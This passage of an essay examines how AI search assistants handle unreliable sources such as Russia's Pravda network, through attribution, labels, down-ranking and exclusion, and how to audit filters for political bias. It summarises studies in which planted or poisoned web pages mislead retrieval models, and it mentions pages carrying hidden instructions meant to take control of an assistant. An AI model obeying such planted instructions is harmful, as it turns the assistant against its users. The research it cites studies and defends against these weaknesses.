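- NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim.
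- A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a user who wanted misinformation. Three of the 13 prompts in the later study concerned claims that major outlets had already widely debunked.
- NewsGuard tested six chatbots that the later study left out, and didn't publish separate results for each one, so nobody can compare the four that both studies covered.
- The later test took place almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, when there were more corrections for a search to find.

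The published figures don't show how much each difference contributed, but it is plausible that time had an effect. In an informal test published by the University of Technology Sydney in November 2025 (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims from NewsGuard's audit and linked to fact-checkers.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues also asked why the Pravda network appears in answers. They blamed data voids, topics with so few good pages that poor or planted ones fill the search results. NewsGuard had described a different cause, "LLM grooming", in which an operator floods the web so that language models absorb its claims. If volume alone worked, Pravda should have appeared on every sort of topic, but 14 of its 34 appearances came from NewsGuard's very specific prompts and the other 20 from prompts that matched details found only in Pravda's own stories, such as those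 about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

This is good evidence that a flood of articles doesn't displace proper reporting on well-covered subjects, but weaker evidence that the flood is harmless. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that an operator who wanted to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day will have a page in many voids even if its operator doesn't target them.

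A single page can be enough to exploit a data void. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, found that one planted page on a neglected topic appeared in 31% of answers from three chatbots. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the page carried a warning, and asking in a sceptical tone made little difference. The researchers chose topics with little reliable coverage, so the rate for ordinary questions should be far lower.

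In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 newer false claims from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. They were also less likely than the first page of traditional search results to leave a false claim completely unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich. It found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

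Blocking the Pravda sites would therefore change few everyday answers. For an obscure question, it might leave the assistant with nothing to read, in which case it should tell the user that it found no reliable report. NewsGuard adds that the network keeps opening new sites, and that its claims remain available from the outlets it copies. A blocklist of web addresses soon goes out of date, so the rule has to cover the operator and any new site that investigators can link to it.

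### Deception and opinion

A rule against deception is viewpoint-neutral if it is worded narrowly enough. It could exclude any site, whichever side it takes, that impersonates another outlet, invents its authors or newsroom, or conceals that one operator runs several supposedly independent sites.

The wording should not cover sites that only withhold information, such as a dissident's blog under an obvious pseudonym. Coordination is also not deceptive in itself. A newspaper chain may print the same agency report in fifty towns, and twenty tenants' unions may post the same statement on rent control, as long as readers can tell where the text came from.

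"Propaganda" is a much less reliable reason to exclude a source, because people tend to use the word for persuasion they dislike. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. They also filtered Russian-language text by topic, since most of it comes from inside Russia, where the law restricts what people may publish.

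The concern behind the topic filter is reasonable, because censorship distorts what a model can learn from Russian text. But such a filter could also remove an honest article by a Russian critic of the war and keep the same article in another language. An assistant can exclude the Pravda sites based on evidence about who runs them, whereas the topic filter treats a text's language and subject as signs of its politics.

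Legal Insurrection, an openly partisan conservative American law blog, covered NPR's discovery in Smith (2026), *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats*. The article has a named author, the site links to the foundation behind it, and the description under the headline credits NPR and notes that nobody knows who runs the network. A rule against partisan sites would exclude both Legal Insurrection and the Kalamazoo Beacon, while a rule against deception would exclude only the Beacon. An assistant might still prefer NPR's article, because NPR did the reporting.

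Two sites in Alaska are harder to classify. According to Novaknown, the Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, identified American Independent Media as the publisher of The Alaska Independent and the Republican-aligned group One Nation as the publisher of The Alaska Navigator. If a site like these names its owner on an inside page, a careful visitor can learn who runs it, but someone reading an assistant's answer sees only a name that sounds like a newspaper. The assistant is then partly responsible for the deception, and could correct it by naming the owner.

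As with checks on accuracy, the results will be lopsided if investigators examine only one kind of source. Viginum looks for foreign interference, so an AI company that relied entirely on such agencies would miss domestic deception.

The Pravda network also publishes true stories. NewsGuard had found 207 false claims on it by March 2025. Even if each had appeared in 1,000 articles, that would be 207,000 articles, compared with 3.6 million published in 2024 alone. A rule that removed only false pages would leave most of the network in place.

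If five sites in a Russian propaganda network carried the same accurate report of a train crash, an assistant that took them for independent outlets would count five confirmations where there was only one. It would make the same mistake with a false report. The assistant loses little by excluding the sites, because it can read the original report instead. The Russian government's opinions would also still be available from broadcasters such as RT, which are open about their state ownership.

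## Choosing between exclusion, lower ranking and a label

A rule against fake newsrooms doesn't cover a state broadcaster that is open about its ownership, but the broadcaster may still publish false claims about its government's wars. Blocking it for every question is the most drastic of several ways an AI company can deal with such a source.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it costs the reader | Can the reader notice and undo it? |
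|---|---|---|---|
| Use with attribution | Mistaking one source's claim for an established fact | A slightly longer answer | Yes, because the answer names the source |
| Use with a second source | An error or invention by a single source | True reports that only one outlet has | Only if the answer mentions the missing confirmation |
| Label | Trusting an unfamiliar name | Possible prejudice, from a rating that may be wrong | Yes, by ignoring the label |
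| Down-ranking | A poor page crowding out a better one | Pages that fall too low for the assistant to read | Rarely, though another wording may find the page |
| Exclusion for some questions | Mistakes on subjects where the source has a bad record | Anything true that it published on those subjects | Only if the company discloses the rule and allows exceptions |
| Exclusion for all questions | Harm that any use of the source would cause | Everything it published, including evidence of its own claims | Only if the company discloses the block and allows exceptions |

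The order reflects how much each remedy removes from the answer, not how visible the remedy is. A company can publish a blocklist, but a search engine that down-ranks sites, as DuckDuckGo did with sites linked to Russian disinformation in 2022, usually doesn't show which results it has moved.

### Why start with the mildest remedy

The main reason to prefer a mild remedy is that raters make mistakes. In the earlier example of a rater who judged 90% of sites correctly, half of the flagged sites were reliable. Users can read a labeled site and notice that the label is wrong, but blocking the site hides the pages that would reveal the mistake.

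Exclusion also leaves more questions unanswered. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the trade-off between a hand-picked collection of sources, which a service can trust but which won't cover every question, and the open web, which has something on almost any subject but varies widely in quality. An assistant limited to five medical sites may answer safely about common diabetes drugs but find nothing about a new one.

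A milder remedy is better only if it works, and a company can test that. Suppose a source is wrong on 100 questions. The assistant repeats the error in 40 answers when it reads the source without a label and in 12 when it sees a label. It still repeats the error in 10 when the company excludes the source, because other pages contain the same error. The label does nearly as well as exclusion, so the company should use it. If the label only reduced the errors to 38, the company would need something stronger. It should also test questions that the source answers correctly, because a label that makes the assistant ignore everything from a source has the same effect as exclusion.

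### Goldman's case for withholding information

The philosopher Alvin Goldman made the opposing case in a 1991 paper, which *Epistemic Paternalism and Epistemic Value* treats as the only substantial discussion of the subject until then. According to *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism*, he used the term "epistemic paternalism" for cases where someone who controls communication substitutes their own judgement for the audience's to improve what the audience believes. One of his examples is the American criminal trial, where judges keep some evidence from jurors, such as hearsay or a defendant's past crimes, partly to make the jury more likely to reach the truth.

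The argument for exclusion is that more evidence can make people less accurate, and sometimes it does. Jurors who hear about an old burglary may convict for the wrong reason, and a parent who reads ten frightening anecdotes about a vaccine may overlook a large trial. Labeling the evidence is another remedy. A judge can do something similar by admitting a witness's past conviction and instructing the jury to use it only to decide whether the witness is honest.

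Goldman also has to assume that the person in control can tell which evidence will mislead. A judge examines one piece of evidence in one case, while an AI company that writes a blocklist decides about whole websites before anyone has asked a question. The company is more likely to be right about a narrow group, such as sites selling fake cancer cures, than about everything a partisan magazine publishes.

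The argument also depends on the controller acting for the audience's benefit. *On Epistemic Domination*, a 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes control over the flow of evidence as a substantial power because it influences what other people believe. An AI company may have its own reasons to use that power, such as pleasing an advertiser or a government. Courts have some protection against abuse, since the lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge has excluded and can appeal, whereas the publisher of a blocked website may never learn that it was blocked.

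Finally, the argument assumes the goal is true belief. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of paracetamol wants the right number, and loses nothing if the assistant skips a page with the wrong one. But someone who asks whether rent control works may want to understand why people disagree, and an answer that left out one side wouldn't help with that, even if its conclusion were correct.

Goldman's argument is therefore strongest when a question has a known answer, tests show that a source misleads, and somebody can challenge the decision. It only weakly supports hiding an opinion to keep readers from adopting it.

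The model reads the pages and the user reads the answer, so a page that misleads the model might not mislead the user. The company could keep such a page out of the model's input and still show the user a link to it.

### Whether models take credibility into account

A label can improve an answer only if the model gives the labelled page less weight. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) compared paragraphs that competed to answer a question. A paragraph's similarity to the question predicted whether a model would choose it, for every model except GPT-4, but its readability and range of vocabulary did not. The study tested models of the LLaMA-2 generation, which are long out of date, and newer experiments vary the source directly.

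Models respond to the stated source of a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 downloadable models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event, and attributed each table to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the same social media user's table twice, all 13 models shifted towards it, although the copy added no evidence.

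Telling the models to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Combining extra training with a prompt about credibility reduced one small model's bias towards repeated claims by up to 79.2%. An assistant could instead remove duplicates before the model reads the results, but Schuster and colleagues warn that this is harder on real web pages than in their tables. The bias matters most for networks such as Pravda, which publish the same claims on many sites.

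Models also favour particular names. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names attached, and several models consistently preferred some outlets. Telling the models to disregard these preferences was largely ineffective. Some of the preferences made sense. Models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health, but only 19% for papers on computer vision. Other preferences didn't make sense, such as GPT-4.1 Nano preferring Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but 53% under its X handle.

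*Brand-as-Memory* found something similar in models that read images of news pages. Brand and web address influenced the models' judgements of credibility, while the author and format had almost no effect. So a famous name works as a label that no one at the AI company approved, and a site that copies the name may benefit.

The most direct test of explicit labels had discouraging results. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 418 factual questions, using web search results rewritten to contain a plausible wrong answer. One set of results, for example, named a former German chancellor as the current one. On average, the models repeated the wrong answer 68.0% of the time. Even on questions they could answer correctly without searching, they switched to the wrong answer 56.4% of the time. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8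 and Grok 4.6, adopted about half of the false answers on a smaller set of questions.

Labelling a result as having low reliability reduced these errors in every model that Yang and colleagues tested with the label, but in Gemma-4-31B the share of false results that misled the model only fell from 66.0% to 63.6%. Instructions to verify the results offered a better balance, because they reduced errors without much loss of accuracy when the results were correct.

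Instructions to check sources don't always work well. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source supported an unusual figure with statistics that were mathematically impossible for the study it described. The impossible statistics increased that source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. When told to check the numbers, some models trusted the impossible statistics less, but they also trusted valid statistics less.

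The two studies may differ because a model can often check a factual answer against its own knowledge or another search, while Pradhan and Goley's models had only the chat. The models were much better at naming the specific fault when they saw one claim at a time, at least for the easier kinds of fault. An assistant might therefore do better if it checked each page separately before combining them. But it would have to ignore vague complaints, because the models also criticised every valid claim.

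The company also can't rely on a model to supply the warning. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that models recognised only 12–18% of the retracted articles in its test, though they wrongly called sound articles retracted just 0.1% of the time. The company would have to take retraction notices from a database. Models are similarly weak at scoring general credibility. Three models in *Beyond Belief* (2026) rated genuine information only 0.38 to 0.62 points above machine-generated narratives on a seven-point scale, although not everything in those narratives was false.

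A single false page can greatly reduce an assistant's accuracy. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial internets and placed one convincing false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, though thousands of other articles were available and it could keep searching. It made hardly any more searches and page visits than it did without the false article. Accuracy among a small group of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%.

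Those models are old, and Shah and Ozgur tested only the top position, so the experiment doesn't show how much ranking sources lower would help. Ordinary chatbots also did better in the July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard. However, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Those sources may have misled Claude, or they may be more common on subjects that few other outlets cover.

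### Labels that readers can see

Even a label that has little effect on the model may help the user by showing where a claim comes from and giving a reason to doubt it. In an example from NPR, a user asked ChatGPT about a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign. ChatGPT said that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

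Librarians are wary of labels because a label can discourage people from reading a work. The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems*, adopted in its current form in May 2025, accepts neutral labels that help people find things, such as "mystery" on a novel. It opposes labels meant to influence opinions about a work, and treats their use to restrict access as censorship. The association also tells libraries not to endorse ratings and, if a catalogue includes them, to show users who produced them.

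The American Library Association's *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A*, last updated in 2019, is stricter, telling libraries to leave film ratings out of catalogue records and objecting even to a note that a graphic novel "contains mild violence". This would be too strict for an assistant, which has to tell users something about sources they can't see. But the distinction between information and persuasion is still useful. Users can check whether a source is "owned by the Russian government", whereas "untrustworthy" is a judgment. Even the factual label can be prejudicial if the company applies it only to sources owned by governments it dislikes.

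NewsGuard's browser extension has shown its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini since 12 May 2026, but OpenAI and Google didn't build the ratings into their products. If ChatGPT cites TASS, Russia's state-owned news agency, subscribers see a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to "proceed with maximum caution", according to NewsGuard (2026). They can also open an explanation of the rating.

The rating names its author, as the library association demands, and only people who choose to install the extension see it. The advice to be cautious is still an attempt to influence the reader, so a library that put it in a catalogue would break the association's rules. The extension also can't change what the model has read, because it puts a score beside each cited source after ChatGPT has written the answer. A page that the model used without citing gets no score.

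Ratings raise more concern if the AI company uses them where users can't see them. Sibarium (2026) reports in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, that NewsGuard announced a machine-readable version of its ratings for AI companies in February 2023. The headline accuses NewsGuard of rating Chinese propaganda above many American news sources. Such a ranking is possible under a points system that also rewards practices such as labelling advertising and naming authors. A label listing the criteria a site failed would give users more information than the total score, and would let them judge whether the accusation is fair.

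### Letting users choose

Google lets people mark websites as Preferred Sources. It now labels links to those sites in AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as in its Top Stories carousels. Any site that publishes fresh content is eligible. Google's *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* reports that people have selected more than 345,000 different sources and are twice as likely to click on a source they prefer.

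The Decoder's *Google's "Preferred Sources" feature is a free pass for more garbage* argues that Google already knows which outlets are reliable and is shifting the responsibility to users. It predicts that very few people will choose any sources, and that Google will point to the option when European regulators ask how it selects them. Google's figures don't refute this criticism, because the 345,000 figure counts websites, not users. The higher click rate is also unsurprising, since people chose sites they liked.

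The Decoder offers no evidence of Google's motives, and the feature has some value for its users. But a "Preferred" label on a link gives them limited control. Google doesn't promise in its announcement that the model will rely more on preferred sites when it writes an answer, or that users can bring back a site Google has excluded. A user who prefers only outlets from one side may also get a narrower selection.

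The library filters that the Supreme Court upheld in 2003 are a better model for undoing a block, because an adult could ask a librarian to switch them off. The American Library Association's *Restricted Access to Library Materials* warns that filters can block a wide range of lawful information, and asks libraries to adopt procedures that help users reach it. Similarly, if a user asked for a blocked site by name, an assistant could explain the block and offer to read the page for that one answer. This would help only users who knew or suspected that the site was missing.

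### When exclusion is justified

Some sources do harm that a label or lower ranking can't prevent. If a website contains malware, a user may click the link before reading the label next to it. A page can also contain hidden instructions meant to take control of the assistant, and these can work as soon as the model reads them. The company should exclude such pages even when a user asks for them, and restore a hacked site once its owner has repaired it.

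Fraud usually justifies exclusion too, because a site that impersonates a newspaper adds nothing reliable to what the real newspaper published. If a user asks about the fraud itself, an investigator's report can describe it. The company may be legally required to exclude illegal content, but laws differ between countries, so a court order in one country isn't a reason to exclude a page everywhere.

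The remaining reason for excluding a source is that the model can't discount what it reads. This is a fault in the model, so the same source might be safe to use with a later one. A company that excludes a source for this reason should have test results to support the decision, and should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model. It should limit the exclusion to the kinds of questions on which the model failed.

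### One state-owned outlet, three questions

TASS shows why a single decision about a source is often too crude. NPR reported that Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026 and that Kremlin-aligned outlets falsely blamed Ukraine.

If a user asks how the Russian government explained the damage, attribution is enough. A sentence that begins "According to the Russian state news agency TASS" makes it clear whose account this is.

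NewsGuard found ChatGPT citing TASS on Ukrainian border crossings. TASS's figures might be correct, but its owner, the Russian state, is a party to the war. If a user asks how many people crossed a Ukrainian border post last week, the assistant should look for a second source, such as figures from the country across the border. If it finds no independent figure, it can give TASS's number as a Russian claim and say that it couldn't confirm it.

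If the user asks who damaged the monastery, the assistant should rank TASS below independent reporting and the available physical evidence. Excluding TASS entirely seems unnecessary at first, because every chatbot in NPR's test rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. If the company's own tests showed its model repeating TASS's version despite the lower ranking, the company should exclude TASS from searches about who carried out an attack.

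The company should run those tests in several languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that assistants' answers differ more between languages when the assistants retrieve state media aimed at foreign audiences. It also found that Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, while Ukraine's concentrate on Ukraine. An English search about a third country may therefore turn up Russia's view much more often than Ukraine's. The same three remedies should apply to Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency, for questions about the war, because its owner is also a party to it.

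## Testing whether a filter favours one side

A rule written to treat TASS and Ukrinform alike may still favour one of them. The person who applies it might look harder for errors in one agency's reports, or the search program might rank one agency lower for a reason nobody intended. Detecting this requires testing how the rule affects sources on each side.

An insider can test a filter by switching it off, keeping everything else the same and seeing which sources come back. The main published audits come from outsiders, who can count the sources an assistant cites. That count combines the effects of the index, the ranking, any blocklist and the model's choices.

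### What outsiders have counted

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) used questions that people asked on the website AI Search Arena between March and May 2025. Visitors could ask whatever they liked and compared the answers of two AI search models. Yang collected 366,087 citations from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, and 9% of these citations led to news outlets.

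Yang placed the outlets politically using data on 1.5 million American Twitter users and their voter registration. An outlet's score was closer to −1 the more its links came from Democrats, and closer to +1 the more they came from Republicans. Yang counted outlets below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above 0.33 as right-leaning. Yang judged quality by the combined expert ratings compiled by Lin and colleagues, and called an outlet high-quality if it scored at least half the maximum.

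| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Centre outlets | 85.2% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| The 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |

(Yang's text gives the centre shares for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but then the columns don't add up to 100%.)

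Most citations went to outlets in the centre. Among the rest, citations of left-leaning outlets outnumbered those of right-leaning ones by about 20 to 1 at Perplexity and nearly 50 to 1 at OpenAI. OpenAI's models also relied heavily on a few outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%, so a mistaken decision about either agency would affect a large share of answers.

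In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the politics nor the quality of the sources had a significant effect on which answer people preferred, so a company can't count on its users to notice when a filter favours one side.

Ordinary search engines lean left too, at least by the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings that Zhang and colleagues used. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), both the mean and the median were below zero for Google, Bing and all six AI tools. Of the domains Gemini cited, 6.4% scored below −5. Zhang and colleagues called Grok the least neutral because the sources in only 16% of its responses averaged exactly zero. This is an odd test of neutrality, since an answer can pass by citing a single outlet rated zero but fail by citing one outlet at −2 and another at +3.

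In an audit revised in May 2026, Minici and colleagues compared three assistants with Google News rather than with a neutral midpoint. Across 24 topics, Google News returned an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 13.1 and GPT-4o mini 11.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash returned 15.2, but its difference from Google News could have been due to chance. Claude and GPT-4o mini chose somewhat more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, and Gemini chose slightly more left-leaning ones.

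This doesn't contradict Yang, because an assistant can be to the right of Google News and still cite far more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones. Both audits found OpenAI's models less left-leaning than Google's.

*Google News Bias in 2026* (2026), by the bias-rating company AllSides, measured the political lean of Google News using 218 articles that appeared on its home page over two weeks in November 2025. By AllSides' ratings, 73% came from outlets on the left, 25% from the centre and 1% (about two articles) from the right. The left's share was 61% in 2022.

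AllSides warns that changes to its ratings affect the comparison between years. Its two examples, the Associated Press and the Guardian, can't explain the rise, because both moved from "Lean Left" to "Left" and those ratings count towards the same total. Outlets that AllSides first rated during those years could explain some of the rise.

Other aggregators gave similar results, according to Dallas Express. Bing News took 72% of its articles from the left and 5% from the right, Yahoo News 53% and 2%, and Apple News 50% and 2%. Google objected to the "arbitrary ratings" and the "tiny two-week snapshot", and argued that AllSides had overlooked personalisation. The complaint about the ratings is harder to dismiss than the other two. Those are weak because AllSides found much the same pattern four years in a row and looked only at sections that Google doesn't personalise.

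*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined the sources models cite when they check political claims. The researchers gave models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had already rated. Two search-enabled versions of GPT-4o cited at least one web page for 63–64% of the claims, and for 44–46% they linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim. The sources they cited mostly had high NewsGuard scores and leaned left, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact.

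DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, which greatly improved their accuracy, measured as agreement with PolitiFact's verdicts. If PolitiFact were harder on one party, a model that copied its verdicts would therefore repeat the bias and still score well.

These four audits of AI tools are not fully independent of each other. Yang used the same Twitter audience scale as DeVerna and colleagues, and Kai-Cheng Yang worked on both studies. Zhang and colleagues relied on Media Bias/Fact Check, as did Minici and colleagues.

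### Officials, reporters and foreign outlets

An audit that sorts outlets only into left and right can miss other kinds of bias. Waugh (2026), in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, an October article in the British trade magazine Press Gazette, reports on a study by Searchable. Searchable specialises in visibility in AI search, so it has a commercial interest in showing publishers that assistants overlook them. The company asked five AI services 20 questions about each of 100 British towns and cities, using 30,000 prompts in all. ChatGPT went to councils or other government sources for 81.3% of the questions and to local news for 0.9%.

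The second figure needs care because Waugh also reports that ChatGPT cites local newspapers at a rate of 21.2% and national ones at 18.8%, and doesn't explain how 21.2% fits with 0.9%. The percentages may be shares of different totals. The general direction is more certain, because only one local title, Wales Online, was among ChatGPT's 20 most cited news sources, in 18th place. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of answers to questions about crime.

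A council's website is the best source for the date of a planning meeting, but a poor one for judging whether the council should have approved the plan. Similarly, a police force is not an independent judge of its own work. Axios' *Google AI search boosts city of San Diego's news narrative* (2026) describes a search for San Diego's 2026 budget proposal that produced an AI Overview whose first reference, above the links to news organisations, was Inside San Diego, a news site run by the city.

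Minici and colleagues saw a similar preference in Claude, which cited the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and campaign groups such as Human Rights Watch more than Google News did. They suspect Claude was looking for original documents. That is usually good research practice, but it can leave out reports by journalists who checked those documents and found problems.

An assistant can also favour sources from some countries over others. Timothy Koskie of the University of Sydney examined hundreds of Copilot's news summaries and found that they favoured international outlets over Australian ones, according to the university's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026).

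Before counting, an auditor should decide which sides to compare. For a question about a council's housing policy, the council and its critics matter more than the national parties.

### Why a tilt alone proves little

None of these figures shows that a company excluded anyone for their opinions. AllSides says its own work on Apple News and other aggregators did not investigate whether the leanings were intentional. A tilt can have several other causes.

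A political lean in an assistant's sources may come from the search index rather than the filter. If Bing's results lean left, pages picked from them at random would also lean left, even without a filter.

An imbalance in the sources an assistant uses may come from publishers' decisions. In IPPR's British test, ChatGPT used the left-leaning Guardian far more than three outlets on the right: the Telegraph appeared in 4% of its answers, GB News in 3% and the Sun in 1%, according to City AM. The gap may reflect a political preference, but the Guardian's deal with OpenAI and the BBC's block on ChatGPT may also have contributed. Before drawing a conclusion, an auditor should check which outlets block the assistant's crawler and which have licensed their articles.

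A skew could also arise because publishers on one side are less reliable. DeVerna and colleagues leave open whether the left skew in their results came from the model, the search system or a real link between publishers' accuracy and their politics. The AllSides *News Aggregator Bias Chart* can't resolve this either, because AllSides states that it does not indicate accuracy.

The choice of questions also affects the results. Most people in Yang's sample asked about subjects such as technology, sport and entertainment, and the Guardian received 0.6% of the OpenAI models' news citations. In IPPR's test, which used news questions in Britain some months later, the Guardian received 27% of ChatGPT's citations of publishers, according to Press Gazette. Wording matters too, so a careful auditor testing searches on rent control, for example, asks about its harms, asks about its benefits, and asks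 a neutral question about the policy.

A filter's measured tilt may depend on the scale used to rate outlets. Yang's scale is based on who shares an outlet's links, which puts the Associated Press, CNN, the New York Times and the Guardian in the centre. AllSides puts all four on the left. Changing only the Associated Press to AllSides' rating would have raised the left-leaning share of OpenAI's news citations in Yang's study from 14.5% to about 27%.

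Minici and colleagues had the same difficulty measuring reliability. Media Bias/Fact Check rated Claude's sources as slightly less factual than those in Google News, but all three assistants chose more reliable sources than Google News did according to Wikipedia's perennial sources list. If an auditor reports only one scale, the result may reflect the rater's judgments as much as the assistant's choice of sources.

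### What a fair result would look like

An auditor needs a baseline to judge whether a result is tilted. In an invented example, an assistant gives 65% of its citations on rent control to outlets that support the policy. Those outlets have 45% of the audience but published 72% of the accurate articles on the subject (1,800 of 2,500), so they are overrepresented by the first measure and underrepresented by the second.

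| Baseline | Supporters' expected share | What 65% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 50% | A tilt of 15 points towards supporters |
| Share of audience | 45% | A tilt of 20 points towards supporters |
| Share of reliable output | 72% | A tilt of 7 points towards opponents |

Equal numbers of sources on each side suit a question about values, such as whether tenants' security matters more than owners' freedom to set prices. They work badly for a question of fact when most of the good evidence supports one answer, such as whether a vaccine is safe.

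An audience-share baseline compares the result with what people choose to read. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* used such a baseline for an Icelandic assistant, comparing the audiences of the news outlets the assistant cited with the whole population. RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source, did not appear in any of 287 answers, a gap that was obvious without any political score. But popular outlets aren't necessarily accurate, and an assistant that followed audience share strictly would hardly ever cite a small specialist publication.

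Reliable output is the best baseline for factual questions, because it reflects what an assistant would find if it judged pages only on their accuracy. But someone has to decide which articles are accurate, and a side with more money can publish more accurate articles. Counting each original report once, however many sites reprint it, reduces the second problem.

An auditor can test a filter by comparing search results with it on and off. If one side receives 65% of the citations either way, the filter didn't cause the imbalance. If that side's share rises from 55% to 65% with the filter on, the filter caused the increase, and the auditor can ask whether the outlets it removed should have been excluded.

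### A worked audit

A company might test the accuracy of 100 outlets that support rent control and 100 that oppose it. If 10 supporters and 30 opponents fail, and the company's filter removes all 40, the effect is unequal because the opposing side loses three times as many outlets. The company has still treated both sides equally, because it applied the same standard to every outlet.

The auditor then finds that the filter also removed some outlets that had passed.

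| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Outlets at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Failed the accuracy test and removed | 10 | 30 |
| Passed the accuracy test | 90 | 70 |
| Passed, but removed anyway | 5 (5.6%) | 14 (20%) |
| Still available to the assistant | 85 | 56 |

Among outlets that passed the test, the filter was more than three times as likely to exclude opponents as supporters. At the supporters' rate, it would have removed about 4 of the 70 opponents, so around 10 exclusions need another explanation. If the outlets that passed are equally accurate, the filter is treating the two sides differently.

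The totals alone, 15 exclusions against 44, don't show how much of the gap was deserved. Attributing the whole gap to the accuracy test would overlook those 10 outlets.

The auditor should also ask whether chance could explain the result. With 160 outlets this is unlikely, since a filter that ignored opinion would exclude opponents this disproportionately well under one time in a hundred. A smaller audit might find that the filter had removed 1 of 18 supporters and 3 of 14 opponents. These percentages are similar to those in the larger audit, but by chance alone at least three of the four excluded outlets would be opponents about one time in five.

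Another possibility is that the outlets that passed differ in accuracy. Perhaps 10 of the 90 supporters only just passed, compared with 28 of the 70 opponents. If the filter removed half of the borderline outlets on each side and none of the others, it would remove 5 supporters and 14 opponents. The company might still be wrong to remove outlets that had passed, but it would be making the same mistake on both sides. To rule this out, the auditor should compare outlets with similar scores instead of treating all those that passed as one group.

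If a gap remains, the next step is to read the recorded reason for each of the 19 exclusions. Some reasons, such as malware or a publisher's own crawler block, may have nothing to do with accuracy or opinion. A reason like "low quality" deserves the closest look if it appears mostly on one side.

### If the accuracy test is biased

The calculation relies on the accuracy test, and an opponent of rent control could object that the people who ran the test were biased. The objection is serious because a biased test can hide unequal treatment. If 10 of the 30 opponents who failed the test were actually accurate, the filter removed 24 of 80 accurate opponents. That raises their removal rate from 20% to 30%, while the rate for supporters stays at 5.6%.

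Agreement among several rating organisations is some reassurance, but they might share a bias, so the auditor should test the checkers directly.

An auditor can remove the outlet, the author and any other obvious clues from a random sample of articles, with the same number from each side, and have the checkers judge them again. If articles by the checkers' opponents fail less often once the names are hidden, the names had influenced the first verdicts. Some clues will remain, because an article's conclusion usually reveals which side it is on.

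To test whether checkers favour one side, an auditor can take accurate articles from both sides and plant the same error in each, such as a rent increase of 12% where the official table has 2%. Fair checkers should catch the error equally often on both sides. If they catch 90% of the errors in opponents' articles and 60% of those in supporters' articles, they are reading opponents' articles more strictly, even though every error they reported was real.

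The auditor can also recruit checkers who disagree about rent control and have them judge the same claims separately. Bias is an unlikely explanation if they all agree that a figure is wrong. When they split along political lines, someone should recheck the documents, and the company shouldn't exclude an outlet based on those claims alone.

Researchers have also tried to check outside ratings by measuring what outlets publish. *Unveiling the Hidden Agenda* (2023) sorted Italian news about vaccines by its attitude (for, against or neutral) and by the event it covered (good, bad or neutral), then compared the results with a third party's reliability ratings. Separating attitude from event matters because an outlet can describe each event fairly and still report only the bad ones. If pairs of outlets had the same record of errors but different ratings, and the lower-rated outlet was always more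 critical of vaccines, the rater would need to justify the difference. Low ratings for vaccine critics don't show bias by themselves, because many claims against vaccines are false.

### Paired tests

Real outlets differ in so many ways that no comparison between them is perfect. A paired test avoids this problem by changing one thing and keeping everything else the same.

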